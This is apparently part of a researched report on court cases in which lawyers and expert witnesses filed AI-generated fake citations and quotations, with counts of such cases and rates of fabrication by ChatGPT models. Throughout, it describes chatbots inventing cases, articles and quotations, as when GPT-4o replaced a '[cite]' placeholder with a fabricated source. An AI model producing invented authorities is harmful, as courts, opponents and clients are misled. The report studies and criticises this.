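The plaintiffs reported on May 20 that *Mack* did not seem to exist. In June, Goldberg Segalla apologized for one improper citation after what it called an "exhaustive investigation". At a hearing on July 17, Mason said three times that the problem involved a single case. He had known about *Mack* for 58 days by then, which was roughly enough time to read every case cited in the motion at a rate of one a day.

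Above the Law's *Biglaw AI Apocalypse Brews As One Fake Case Turns Into Litany* (2025) describes how the plaintiffs' lawyers looked again and, within five days, filed a motion listing errors in three documents. By Cushing's account, they found fourteen places where the post-trial motion cited cases for points those cases did not establish. They found seven wrong citations or false quotations in a January filing. A February request for more time contained five more errors and a second non-existent case, *First Chicago Bank v. Brandwein*. The plaintiffs had not opposed that request, so they had no earlier reason to read it closely.

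Many of the cases in the post-trial motion were real, but their outcomes were not what the motion claimed.

| Case | According to the motion | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|
| *Barry v. Owens-Corning* | The court approved a reduction of excessive damages | The court refused to reduce a $12 million verdict |
| *Hollis v. R. Latoria Construction* | The damages were too high | The damages were too low, and there had to be a new trial |
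| *Johnson v. Mers* | A trial court properly reduced an award for pain and suffering | There was no trial, and the defendant won without one |
| *Sears v. Rutishauser* | Speculative damages must be reduced | A defendant may question the plaintiff's doctor about referrals and pay |

Searching for the case names would have found all four cases, which might have reassured a checker, but reading even a summary of each decision would have exposed the problem. Goldberg Segalla blamed AI only for *Mack* and *Brandwein* and did not explain the other errors. Malaty had used ChatGPT for research on all three documents, so it may well have produced some of those errors too. It is also possible that several experienced lawyers made these serious legal errors without it.

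Mason also told Cushing that he had no reason to suspect a fake case because the firm had prohibited AI. But a letter from the firm to the court shows that the ban had applied only to use without prior approval, and that a new policy had replaced it on March 12, five days before Mason filed the motion. The new policy required lawyers who used AI to review its output meticulously.

In December 2025 the Circuit Court of Cook County ordered Mason to pay $10,000 and the firm $49,500. The total covered the 59.5 hours the plaintiffs' lawyer had spent on the problem, at $1,000 an hour. Cushing also struck the sections of the motion on other sources of lead and on excessive damages. He did not sanction Malaty, Woods or O'Connell, partly because the Illinois rule applies to the person who signs. He considered the conduct after the discovery of *Mack* more serious than the original filing.

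### Checking the first citations and trusting the rest

In the Supreme Court of Victoria, Australia, Rishi Nathwani, a King's Counsel (senior barrister), was defending a teenager charged with murder. On July 30, 2025, Justice James Elliott asked the lawyers on both sides whether a Victorian statute allowed him to send the teenager to a youth justice facility, and invited them to answer jointly if they could agree.

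The defence used AI to help prepare the answer. Meredith (2025) reproduces Elliott's account in *Bipartisan Submissions in a Criminal Trial Infected with Hallucinating AI*. The defence told Elliott that someone had checked the initial citations, found them accurate and wrongly assumed that the later ones were correct too. The account leaves unclear who did the checking, how many citations that person opened and whether they checked anything beyond the cases' existence.

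Checking only the first few citations could make a bad document look good if a language model wrote it. A model can write a correct citation and then an invented one, and it is most reliable on famous cases, which lawyers often put first. Inferring that the later citations are real because the first few are would be more reasonable with a human researcher. A colleague who has copied the first few cases correctly has probably been looking at real cases, and will probably go on doing so.

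The prosecution's barristers and solicitors read the draft as a second review. At 4:38 p.m. on August 5 they emailed the defence to say they agreed with its position, and sixteen minutes later the defence sent the draft to the court. The prosecution then admitted that, because it agreed with the conclusion, it had not checked the document.

Prosecutors normally have a reason to look up the cases a defence lawyer cites, since they may find that the cases don't help the defence. Here the prosecutors agreed with the result, so they no longer had that reason. Elliott's request for a joint document was a sensible way to save time, but it also meant neither side was looking for weaknesses in it.

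Elliott's staff could not find some of the cases and asked for copies. Nathwani replied that "[t]hey do not exist". The document also contained invented quotations attributed to a parliamentary speech and an official report. The defence sent a revised version that afternoon, and the prosecution told the court, through the defence, that it had nothing to add.

The revised version cited a statute that did not exist. It also described a provision that parliament had supposedly added to a real statute and later repealed, but parliament had done neither. Elliott found that neither side had properly reviewed this version either. As in *Lacey*, the lawyers removed the false material that the court had noticed but left other false material in.

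AP reported that Nathwani took full responsibility and apologized. The hearing ran a day longer than planned. Elliott wrote that lawyers may not use AI unless they independently and thoroughly verify its output, so checking only the first few citations is not enough.

### Relying on an automatic check

Jacquelene Robinson, one of the lawyers defending State Farm in *Meni-Siliga v. A's Contractor*, thought that software had checked her citations. The Los Angeles lawsuit was over a house that was never fully repaired after a fire. The false citations came from State Farm's side in this case, whereas in *Lacey* they had come from lawyers suing the insurer.

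Robinson used a legal AI tool called Irys. She told the court she had believed it was tied to her firm's Westlaw subscription and "performed an internal cite check", according to CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit*. She was mistaken, and after the homeowner's lawyers raised the problem at a court conference on August 7, 2026, her own review found seven citations to non-existent cases across eight filings, along with incorrect case names and quotations that did not appear in the cited decisions.

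In *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, Brinsa reports that Irys's current documentation describes a separate function called Cite Check and a case search that uses the free database CourtListener. The company markets Irys as an alternative to Westlaw that needs no Westlaw subscription. Brinsa acknowledges that this does not establish which version Robinson used or what she saw on her screen.

Robinson's mistake is easier to understand than a lawyer's trust in ChatGPT, because large firms subscribe to several connected research services and some of these check citations. But a real check produces results, such as a list of the citations the software found and those it could not find, and Robinson apparently filed eight documents without asking to see the results. Even an automatic check might have confirmed only that a case existed, and a person would still have had to verify the quotations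 and the legal points.

Kenneth Katel, the lead trial lawyer from Musick, Peeler & Garrett, said he had not known that Robinson used AI. He accepted full responsibility and said the firm had updated its AI policy. The published accounts do not show whether he had read the filings or opened any of the cases. They are also vague about how much Robinson checked. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1658* says she failed to verify "some" citations, so she may have looked up others.

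### Sullivan & Cromwell's undisclosed review

Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's most prestigious firms, made far more errors than Latham but revealed much less about its review. It represented the provisional liquidators of Prince Global Holdings, a company registered in the British Virgin Islands. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us’* links the company to forced-labour scams in Cambodia. The liquidators were using Chapter 15, the part of US bankruptcy law that lets courts assist foreign insolvency cases. On April 9, 2026, a day after the Chapter 15 case began, the firm filed an emergency motion to protect the company's assets.

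Opposing lawyers from Boies Schiller Flexner found the errors. Andrew Dietderich, a Sullivan & Cromwell partner, learned about them on the evening of April 16 and wrote to Chief Judge Martin Glenn two days later. In the letter, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) admitted that someone had not followed its AI policy. The firm required lawyers to complete two training modules before using generative AI, and in the training it told them to "trust nothing and verify everything". It also had separate requirements for reviewing legal citations, but Dietderich wrote that this review had missed the AI errors and others that seemed to result at least partly from manual mistakes.

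He did not identify the AI tool, the person who used it, or the people who reviewed the motion, and he did not say what the reviewers had opened. They may have compared every citation with its source and missed the differences, or they may have only skimmed the document. The required review may never have taken place. *Prince Global* is therefore weaker evidence about human checking than *Concord*, where Dukanovic described which parts of a citation the reviewers had looked at.

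The schedule attached to the letter gives a much clearer picture of what they missed. It has 42 entries, some with several corrections. Half concern the emergency motion, and the other half concern five other documents in the case. The errors in the motion were of several kinds:

- **Wrong pages.** The motion cited the wrong pages of *BYJU's Alpha*, a Delaware bankruptcy decision, in four separate paragraphs.
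- **The wrong decision.** The corrections change the volume, page and year given for *Soundview Elite*.
- **Wrong quotations from cases.** The motion quoted *Team Systems* as referring to conduct that had "obscured the disposition of estate assets". The corrected version instead quotes the court's "cause for concern" that assets might be moved or hidden.
- **A wrong quotation from a statute.** The motion claimed that section 1519(b) of the Bankruptcy Code allowed relief "on an ex parte basis", meaning without notice to the other side. That subsection actually restricts the court's power to block police and regulatory action.
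- **Clerical slips.** A quotation from *Innua Canada* had the wrong capital letters.

The statutory error is the most surprising because the motion asked for relief under section 1519 and named that section in its title. A bankruptcy lawyer who checked the statute would have seen the mistake in seconds, but one who works with the section regularly may feel no need to look it up. The quotation also sounded reasonable, since a court can sometimes grant emergency relief without notice.

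The firm did not believe that AI had caused the errors in the other five documents. One of those documents, a declaration by the liquidator Paul Pretlove, gave wrong titles for reports by the United Nations human rights office and Amnesty International. These errors resemble the one in *Concord*, which also gave a plausible but wrong title. People make such mistakes without AI, but the firm did not explain how it had distinguished them from mistakes caused by AI.

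Above the Law recommends that a junior lawyer print out the cases and compare them with the brief line by line, and that a more experienced lawyer then do the same. This is slow, but it would have caught the wrong title in *Concord*, which was missed when the article was read for its substance. The second comparison is worth the time only if the second lawyer does not assume that the first found every error.

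Boies Schiller had itself missed AI errors in a joint filing earlier in 2026, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026). The filing was in a lawsuit against Amazon, and a lawyer at another firm, Just Food Law, had used generative AI on it. Boies Schiller's lawyers were better at catching errors in an opponent's motion than in co-counsel's work. Two cases involving different lawyers prove little, and firms do not announce the errors they catch in their own drafts. But lawyers may have more reason to look for false citations in an opponent's filing, where finding one gives them an advantage, than in a colleague's draft, where it delays a filing that everyone else thinks is finished.

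Sullivan & Cromwell filed a corrected motion and said it was considering changes to its training and review. No ruling by Glenn on the errors has been widely reported.

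## Expert witnesses who submitted invented sources

In *Concord*, Latham's lawyers put the wrong title and authors into Olivia Chen's declaration while formatting a footnote. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a Minnesota case about AI-generated election videos, an expert on deception and technology himself added citations to two invented articles to his declaration on the dangers of AI.

### The Minnesota declaration

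In 2023 Minnesota made it a crime to spread deepfakes (realistic fabricated recordings or images of real people) to influence an election. Christopher Kohls, who posts political parodies online as Mr Reagan, and Mary Franson, a state legislator, sued in September 2024. They argued that the law violated freedom of speech and asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the state from enforcing it during the case. Attorney General Keith Ellison opposed the injunction on November 1 and filed declarations from two professors.

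One of these witnesses was Jeff Hancock, a professor of communication at Stanford and founding director of its Social Media Lab. His Stanford biography, as quoted by the AI Incident Database, describes him as "well-known for his research on how people use deception with technology". In February 2023 he had told Stanford's news service that the best language models were accurate 50% or 70% of the time and sometimes made things up.

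Hancock's 12-page declaration had 15 citations, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford misinformation expert accused of using AI to fabricate court statement* (2024). He charged $600 an hour and stated under penalty of perjury that everything in it was true and correct. Ellison relied on it to argue that counterspeech (answering false speech with more speech) is not enough against deepfakes.

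Two of the articles did not exist. In paragraph 19, Hancock wrote that people are more likely to believe deepfake videos than written misinformation, and cited "Deepfakes and the Illusion of Authenticity", supposedly by De keersmaecker and Roets. In paragraph 21, he wrote that people who know about deepfakes may still struggle to tell real content from fake, and cited "The Influence of Deepfake Videos on Political Attitudes and Behavior", supposedly by Hwang, Zhang and Wang. He also listed the wrong authors for a real article.

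The plaintiffs' lawyers looked up the Hwang article and reported in mid-November that it did not exist. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Apparent AI Hallucinations in AI Misinformation Expert's Court Filing Supporting Anti-AI-Misinformation Law* quotes their findings. The journal was real, but the cited pages belonged to unrelated articles. The citation's DOI, a permanent link that identifies a paper, led to an error page, and searches for the title found nothing. Eugene Volokh, who runs the blog, then checked the declaration's other sources and could not find the De keersmaecker article either.

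### How GPT-4o filled in a placeholder

Ellison's office contacted Hancock after reading the motion, and on November 27 it filed his sworn explanation. Techdirt's *Professor Apologizes For Using Fake AI-Generated Citations* reprints the main part. Hancock had searched the literature with Google Scholar and GPT-4o, then outlined the declaration as bullet points in Microsoft Word. He sometimes pasted these points into GPT-4o and asked it to draft a short paragraph from them.

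In two places, Hancock's points ended with "[cite]", a note to himself to add a reference later. GPT-4o apparently treated the note as an instruction. It wrote the paragraph with an invented reference in place of the note. Hancock pasted the result back into Word, then edited the declaration for substance. With the placeholders gone, nothing reminded him to add the real sources.

Lawyers who leave a pincite blank until they have checked a case run the same risk.

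The account is plausible, but Hancock reconstructed it from memory. He could not recall his exact prompts and gave examples of what he would have written. The plaintiffs' lawyers objected that he did not need to rely on memory, because ChatGPT keeps past conversations. They asked Ellison's office to have him preserve those records, and the office passed the request to a lawyer representing Hancock separately. By mid-December he had not given them to the court. The records would have shown what he asked for and how much of GPT-4o's wording he kept.

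### Extensive editing and fake sources

Hancock swore that he had edited the declaration extensively. His opponents called this claim "self-refuting" in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Plaintiffs’ Response Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Keith Ellison’s Motion* (2024). They argued that Hancock, who presented himself as an expert who knew the research on deepfakes, would have noticed two articles he had never heard of if he had reviewed the text carefully.

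People often edit a text without checking its references, though the argument assumes that editing includes checking. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, Cranford read Reeves's changes for grammar and never opened the cases. The layout of Hancock's declaration made it easier to edit without checking, because paragraph 21 gave only "(Hwang et al., 2023)" at the end and the full title was in a bibliography. Hancock could have rewritten every sentence around that reference without seeing anything odd.

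The bibliography is harder to explain because it had only 15 entries, with complete titles. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford misinformation expert admits to ChatGPT ‘hallucinations’ in court statement* (2024) reports that Hancock used GPT-4o and Google Scholar to create the citation list. If he had gone through the list once and asked himself whether he had read each source, he should have stopped at two entries. So he may well have edited the argument extensively, as he swore, but he cannot have reviewed the sources with any care.

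Hancock's opponents also noticed that he had used GPT-4o to summarize articles and had said he was already familiar with "many" of them. They took this to mean he had not read the others. That would be more serious than a lost placeholder, because a model can misdescribe a real article, and a search for the title would not reveal the error. Hancock said the invented references occurred in only two places, but this does not show whether the summaries were accurate.

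### Whether real research supported his claims

Hancock apologized for the citations but stood by every claim. He wrote that recent research supported them all and that he had failed to insert the right references. For paragraph 19, the right reference was a 2021 article he had written with a colleague, Bailenson, which he had already cited two paragraphs earlier.

The plaintiffs' lawyers read the 2021 article, an editorial, and argued that it did not support Hancock's claim. The editorial reported that people detect deception about equally well in text, audio and video, and suggested that deepfakes could have a greater impact than verbal deception. The lawyers' point about detection is weaker than it looks, because detecting a liar on video is a different task from recognising a fabricated video. Their point that the editorial only suggested a greater impact is fair. Hancock's own summary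 of the editorial was that people may be more likely to trust misleading audiovisual information, but in the declaration he stated it as fact.

Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Plaintiffs’ Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Exclude* (2024) accused Hancock of treating citations like ornaments on a Christmas tree, which he could swap without touching the tree. The criticism has some merit, but many experts write this way. After years in a field, they know roughly what the research shows and look for a reference afterwards. The opinion can still be sound, because it rests on everything the expert has read. But a judge, who has not read any of it, can test the opinion only through the sources the expert names.

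### Why the judge excluded the declaration

On January 10, 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota excluded Hancock's entire declaration in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs’ Motion to Exclude*. She did so even though she called his explanation helpful, thorough and plausible, accepted that he had not cited fake sources on purpose, and did not fault him for using AI in his research.

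Her main reason was that Hancock had signed under penalty of perjury, and she thought a court should be able to trust such a statement, whether or not its errors were innocent. The false citations "shatter[ed]" his credibility with her, even if the claims they supported were accurate. It particularly troubled her that Hancock normally validated the citations in his academic articles with reference software but had not done so here. She would have expected him to take more care with a sworn statement than with an article. He may have thought of the software as part of writing for journals, which have their own rules about references, and never have started using it for court work.

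Provinzino also noted that fake sources waste opponents' and courts' time and money. Lawyers faced serious consequences for citing them, and she saw no reason to treat an expert differently.

Ellison had asked to file a corrected version, although his deadline had passed. The plaintiffs argued that he had no good excuse for being late and that new sources would change the substance of the evidence they had already answered. Provinzino denied the request as moot, without ruling on those arguments, because she would not consider Hancock's testimony at all. Her objection was to Hancock as a witness, so correcting the citations would not have resolved it.

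The exclusion did little harm to the state's case. Provinzino admitted the declaration of the other professor, Jevin West of the University of Washington, who addressed many of the same points. She denied the injunction the same day.

The US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit upheld the refusal of Kohls and Franson's injunction on February 9, 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reports that the court found Kohls had no standing to sue because he had labelled his videos as parody, so they were not deepfakes under the statute. Franson had standing, but the court ruled against her because she had waited sixteen months to challenge a law she had voted for.

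Neither reason involved Hancock. The plaintiffs had already won on his declaration, and Ellison had won on the injunction, so neither side had much reason to raise the declaration on appeal. Schulman, Bednarz and colleagues (2026), in *Petition for Rehearing En Banc*, asked all the court's judges to reconsider standing and delay. MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that the court refused without giving reasons. Provinzino's ruling on Hancock therefore stands, but no appeals court has reviewed it, and it covers only the motion for a preliminary injunction.

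### Why knowing the field did not help

Hancock wrote the claims as bullet points before GPT-4o turned them into paragraphs, so the claims were bound to sound right to him. Law360's *4 Do's And Don'ts For Trial Lawyers Using Generative AI* (2025) uses his case as an example of a small error surrounded by correct information, which is harder to notice than an answer that is wrong throughout.

Like the lawyers in *Lacey*, an expert mostly tests a statement by asking whether it fits the field's findings, and a language model given the statement can write a source that matches it. Hancock's sentence in paragraph 19 described deepfakes as "creating a stronger illusion of authenticity", and the invented article had nearly the same phrase in its title, "Deepfakes and the Illusion of Authenticity". GPT-4o probably wrote both in the same answer. A title that contradicted the sentence would have made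 him check the source, but this one seemed to confirm it.

No researcher knows every paper, so an expert who meets an unfamiliar title can easily assume that he missed it. The opponents thought Hancock should have been suspicious of articles he did not recognise, but both invented articles were dated 2023, and he had used GPT-4o partly to catch up on the latest scholarship, so he expected to see work that was new to him.

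Volokh, a law professor and not a communication researcher, needed only the title and a search engine to find that the De keersmaecker article was missing. Knowing the research would have helped later in judging whether the 2021 editorial supported paragraph 19, but it could not replace a search.

Knowing that chatbots invent references did not prevent Hancock's error either, because he did not think he had asked for any in those two paragraphs. A warning to check every AI-generated citation only helps people who realise that their text contains one.

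### The supplement case in Washington

In *LeDoux v. Outliers*, in the US District Court for the Western District of Washington, the false sources in the expert reports came from the lawyer's AI tools rather than from the experts.

JoAnn LeDoux, an Army nurse, sued the makers and sellers of supplements meant to improve thinking. She alleged that the supplements contained amphetamines, which made her fail a military drug test and led to a court-martial. Her lawyer filed reports from several experts. The defendants checked the sources and gave Judge Tiffany Cartwright tables of the errors. Kim (2026), a lawyer at the firm Dechert who writes for a defence-side blog, credits this citation-by-citation checking with turning a case about supplements into one about professional misconduct.

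In *Order to Show Cause* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, Cartwright found that James Kababick's report cited several articles that did not exist or had the wrong authors. The defendants had listed ten such citations. She compared one of them with the real article, which is about telling similar drug molecules apart in a laboratory.

| Detail | In the report | In the real article |
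|---|---|---|
| End of the title | "library matching" | "the use of library match scores as a new source of information" |
| First author | Bynum | Kranenburg |
| Journal | *Forensic Chemistry* | *Forensic Science International* |
| Year | 2022 | 2019 |

The first part of the title was correct, so someone who had read Kranenburg's article might have recognised it and checked no further. In this case, knowing the literature could have made the citation seem more trustworthy.

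A second expert, Ronald Shippee, cited the same ten articles with the same errors, which would be very unlikely if the two scientists had worked separately. Cartwright suspected that the lawyer had been so involved in writing the reports that the experts' independence was at risk. Both of LeDoux's expert reports used the same unchecked list for these references, although filing two reports gives the impression that two specialists reached their conclusions separately.

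LeDoux's lawyer also attributed invented words to the experts. One of her motions contained more than a dozen quotations that did not appear in the reports or testimony she cited. She quoted Kababick on "post-production degradation of stimulant compounds" in dietary supplements, a phrase he never used. In her corrected version, she quoted a real remark that amphetamines degrade over time, which is a different point. Kababick could have caught the false quotation at once if anyone had shown him the motion, but lawyers have no particular duty to send experts every brief that mentions them.

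At a hearing on February 11, 2026, the lawyer "vehemently" denied using AI, according to Law360's *LeDoux v. Outliers Inc et al* (2026). NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* reports that she later conceded she had helped prepare the expert reports, and that the false citations came from two AI tools she said she did not understand how to use. The experts apparently had not verified the citations.

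The court sanctioned her in July. Mealey's *Judge Excludes Expert After AI Errors, Grants Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the amount as $3,000. LeDoux had already lost her claims about amphetamines, and in August the court excluded an expert report she needed for the rest of her case. It held that the invented citations made the expert's opinions inherently unreliable under Rule 702, and it borrowed Provinzino's phrase about shattered credibility. Without that expert, LeDoux lacked enough evidence for a trial, so the court dismissed her claims for good.

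### An expert report that survived

Courts sometimes allow testimony from experts who cited false sources. In litigation over valsartan and related blood-pressure drugs, patients claimed the pills contained NDMA, a chemical linked to cancer. One of their experts, Dr. Sawyer, had used an AI tool to look for studies, and ten of his citations were false. Thomas Vanaskie, a retired appeals judge serving as special master, allowed Sawyer's testimony in September 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Expert Report Admitted Despite AI Hallucinations in Citations* (2025) reprints Vanaskie's conclusion along with arguments from both sides.

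The patients' lawyers said the errors hardly mattered. Most were in two pages of general background on NDMA, and some concerned real sources, such as a government announcement with a broken link. Sawyer's own analysis did not depend on them.

The drug companies responded by citing Sawyer's deposition in May 2025, where he had said that one of the invented articles was real and that he had reviewed it. Their brief calls the article "Yuan 2027"; the year is either a misprint or a clear sign that the article was fake. He also said he recalled reviewing another invented paper and that its link had worked. He admitted the truth only after repeated questions. The companies added that Sawyer had acknowledged taking wording directly from the false sources. Because those sources do not exist, the wording presumably came from the AI tool.

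Vanaskie thought that the false citations might justify making the patients pay some of the other side's costs, and that the companies could question Sawyer about them in front of a jury. But he found that the opinions otherwise came from a reliable scientific method, which was enough to admit them. The companies appealed to the district judge, who had meanwhile decided the case in their favour and therefore did not rule on Sawyer.

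Provinzino and Vanaskie disagreed about what a false source proves. Provinzino thought it showed that the witness had not taken his oath seriously enough, so the accuracy of his claims made no difference. Vanaskie considered the citations separately from the method and left Sawyer's honesty to the jury. The setting explains some of their disagreement. Provinzino was deciding the injunction without a jury, so excluding Hancock's declaration had almost the same effect as giving it no weight. At a trial, exclusion can end a case, as it did for LeDoux, so the argument for letting a jury hear the opinion and the cross-examination is stronger.

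Still, the results are hard to reconcile. Hancock admitted his errors in a detailed sworn statement and had his whole declaration excluded over three citations. Sawyer had ten false citations and, according to the companies, gave false testimony about them, yet his report was not excluded. Vanaskie's approach is better when the false sources are only background, but it is less convincing when the expert has copied the AI tool's wording into the report, because some of the content then has no known source.

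### Lawyers and experts who trust each other

Ellison's office told the court that it had relied on Hancock to draft the substance of his declaration and find the literature for it, and that it had not known about the false citations. Provinzino accepted this but reminded the office's lawyers of their nondelegable duty under Rule 11. The plaintiffs' lawyers made the same point more bluntly, saying that they and Volokh had found the problem using resources that Ellison's lawyers also had.

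The office's trust was understandable. A lawyer has little basis for correcting a Stanford professor on his own subject, and may reasonably worry, as Cartwright's concern in *LeDoux* shows, that too much involvement will make the opinion look like the lawyer's. But a lawyer can open a link to check that an article exists without influencing the expert's opinion.

In *LeDoux*, the experts trusted the lawyer. Scientists who receive a draft from a law office may assume that someone there has checked the references, and lawyers make the same assumption about scientists. Each can also take the other's signature as a sign that the references have been checked.

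As a partial remedy, Provinzino suggested that a reasonable inquiry under Rule 11 may now require lawyers to ask their witnesses whether they used AI in drafting and what they did to verify its output. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attorneys May Have to Ask Expert Witnesses "Whether They Have Used AI"* is devoted to this passage. She did not rule on the point, and she did not sanction Ellison's lawyers for failing to ask.

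The question would probably have worked with Hancock, who was open about his methods once the errors were public and described GPT-4o as a tool that academics use widely. As more experts use such tools, lawyers learn less from hearing that an expert used one, and it becomes more useful to ask how the expert verified the citations. If someone had asked Hancock that on October 31, he would have had to say that he had not run his usual software, and he might then have run it.

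Asking the experts whether they had used AI would have helped much less in the other cases. Kababick and Shippee could perhaps have truthfully said no, because it was the lawyer who had used it. She would have been asking about her own work, and she denied using AI even to a judge. Sawyer claimed under oath to have read articles that did not exist, so his answer to a lawyer would have been weak evidence. Chen might also have said no, because a lawyer had used Claude on her footnote.

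Some experts may also have a reason not to answer fully. In October 2024 a New York court that handles wills and estates held that lawyers must disclose the use of AI in expert evidence. It rejected an expert's declaration after learning that he had used Microsoft's Copilot to check his calculations, according to Route Fifty's *Misinformation expert used AI to draft testimony containing misinformation about AI* (2024). Provinzino objected only to unverified output, but an expert who has heard about the New York decision may fear that any use of AI will get his testimony rejected.

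Looking up the sources does not depend on anyone's candour. At five minutes each, Hancock's 15 citations would have taken an hour and a quarter to look up. A paralegal with no knowledge of deepfakes could have done it, and would have found both invented articles and probably the wrong list of authors. Deciding whether the 2021 editorial supported paragraph 19 would have required someone willing to read it and to tell Hancock, a Stanford professor, that he had overstated his own work.

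## Counts of cases by firm size, experience and year

Several people have tried to count the cases in which lawyers filed fabricated citations, because sworn accounts of single cases cannot establish how often this happens or which lawyers do it most. Their counts rise steeply through 2025 but are much less informative about large firms and experienced lawyers.

### The main collections

Most published figures go back to a list kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches legal data analysis in Paris. He started it in April 2025 because he could find little data on the problem. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and had identified 2,334 by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). His coverage of the United States is especially good because court records there are easier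 to get.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists court and tribunal decisions that discuss the use of AI more than in passing and that find or imply that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, though Charlotin makes some exceptions on his own judgment. A judge's warning and a large fine each count as one case. A false citation that no judge wrote about does not count, so on a strict reading the list would leave out Sullivan & Cromwell's errors in *Prince Global* unless Judge Glenn addresses them.

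The list grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By May 17, 2026, it had 1,455. *Commit or Abstain?* cites the October 19, 2026 version, which had 2,203 matters, 1,264 of them from that year. In 933 of these matters (about 42%), someone had cited a real authority for a point it did not support, so the list covers much more than invented cases.

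The Princeton collection of more than 1,000 filings combines Charlotin's data with cases that Liu and colleagues found themselves, so it is not an independent check on this total. Bloomberg Law's own analysis shows the same steep rise in 2025, from 31 instances in the first quarter to 167 in the third (*Lawyers Caught Misusing AI Fuel Emerging Legal Education Sector*). In Britain, a separate tracker kept by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 cases in October 2026, but it includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones (Lee 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

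### Who filed the false citations

Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded Charlotin's list on October 12, 2026 and counted the American entries. Of these 1,492, people without a lawyer accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. The lawyers' cases rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

Only about 20 entries named neither a lawyer nor a self-represented litigant, and these included judges and prosecutors as well as experts, so experts like Hancock make up a very small part of the list. They may make fewer such errors, or fewer people may look up their references. Experts also file far fewer documents than lawyers do, so they were likely to have few entries in any case.

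The list doesn't record firm size or years in practice, so Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, worked out firm sizes from firms' websites and other sources for *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* She started from the October 9, 2025 version of the list and studied 114 American cases in which a lawyer's filing contained errors that AI had caused or was suspected of causing. The cases involved 129 firms and government offices, because some filings came from more than one firm.

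| Lawyers in the firm | Number in the sample | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2–25 | 51 | 39.5% |
| 26–100 | 4 | 3.1% |
| 101–700 | 5 | 3.9% |
| 701–1,000 | 0 | 0% |
| More than 1,000 | 2 | 1.6% |
| Government offices | 2 | 1.6% |

The two largest firms in the sample were K&L Gates, from *Lacey*, and Morgan & Morgan, from *Wadsworth*. The sample also included Butler Snow, Goldberg Segalla and Ellis George. Pfefferkorn left out cases that Charlotin had tagged as involving an expert, so *Concord* and Latham & Watkins are missing. Gordon Rees, whose lawyer filed the false citations in *Jackson Hospital*, is missing too. Adding those two firms would double the top group from two to four, so its exact share deserves little weight.

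Pfefferkorn also found that the lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 64 of the 114 cases and the defendant in 35. The other 15 cases, such as bankruptcies and family disputes, fit neither label. Large firms often defend companies, so client type and firm size are hard to separate in a sample this small.

Nobody has published a similar breakdown by experience. Schwartz had practiced for about 30 years and Ayala for 15, but a few well-known cases cannot show whether experienced lawyers are overrepresented. Someone would have to look up when the lawyers who signed the filings in the 587 cases involving lawyers joined the bar, then compare them with all lawyers who file papers in court. The lookup would be tedious but possible, since bar admissions are mostly public.

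### Why the counts give no error rate

Pfefferkorn's table has about 32 solo practices for every firm with more than 1,000 lawyers. Comparing their error rates would require knowing how many AI-assisted papers each group filed. Solo lawyers would have a lower error rate than the largest firms if they filed 50 times as many such papers, but a rate more than three times as high if they filed only ten times as many. Courts do not record which filings involved AI, so the ratio is unknown. Pfefferkorn notes that small and solo practices dominate the American legal profession, so they would probably make up much of the list even if every lawyer were equally careless.

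The list also contains only errors that somebody noticed. Large firms tend to face opponents who can pay for a thorough check, as when Boies Schiller read Sullivan & Cromwell's motion, while a solo lawyer's brief in a small dispute may go to someone who has no Westlaw account. Journalists are also more interested in famous firms, and Charlotin relies partly on referrals. These differences would make large firms look worse than they are. But a large firm can also afford to withdraw a filing and pay the other side's costs before a judge writes anything, which would keep the case off the list. It isn't obvious which of these effects is strongest.

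Most of the known cases come from solo and small practices, and some come from firms with enormous resources. The data do not show whether large firms err more or less often than small ones, because the numbers needed to compare their error rates are missing.

An audit that checks every citation in a set of documents avoids these problems. Morgan Lewis audited Butler Snow's filings this way and found no fabricated citations, but it covered the work of only five lawyers at one firm.

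In a much larger audit of scientific papers, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 hallucinated citations appeared in 2025 alone. They were especially common in papers by small teams and by authors early in their careers. This is some evidence that experience or extra co-authors help prevent them, or that these authors use AI differently. The pattern may not hold in law, because a scientist is usually responsible for citations in one narrow field, while a litigator may need authorities on any subject a client brings in.

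### How often chatbots invent cases

Liu and colleagues studied the models rather than the lawyers. They gave eight versions of ChatGPT, released between late 2023 and late 2025, the same 92 requests to draft legal documents. The requests resembled real filings in which courts had found false citations. All eight models had at some point been the default for free users. The models produced more than 8,000 citations, which the researchers looked up on CourtListener and Westlaw.

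A citation counted as false if the case did not exist or if the name and the volume and page belonged to different cases. About 25% of citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The lowest rate, 1.23%, came from a mid-2024 GPT-4o model. The rate for GPT-5.1, from late 2025, was 6.57%, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). The newer models also put more citations in each document, so a person has more to check.

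These rates underestimate how many citations would mislead a judge, because the researchers did not count real cases cited for points they do not support. But they modelled their requests on documents that already contained errors, and a lawyer who pays for a better model may get better results.

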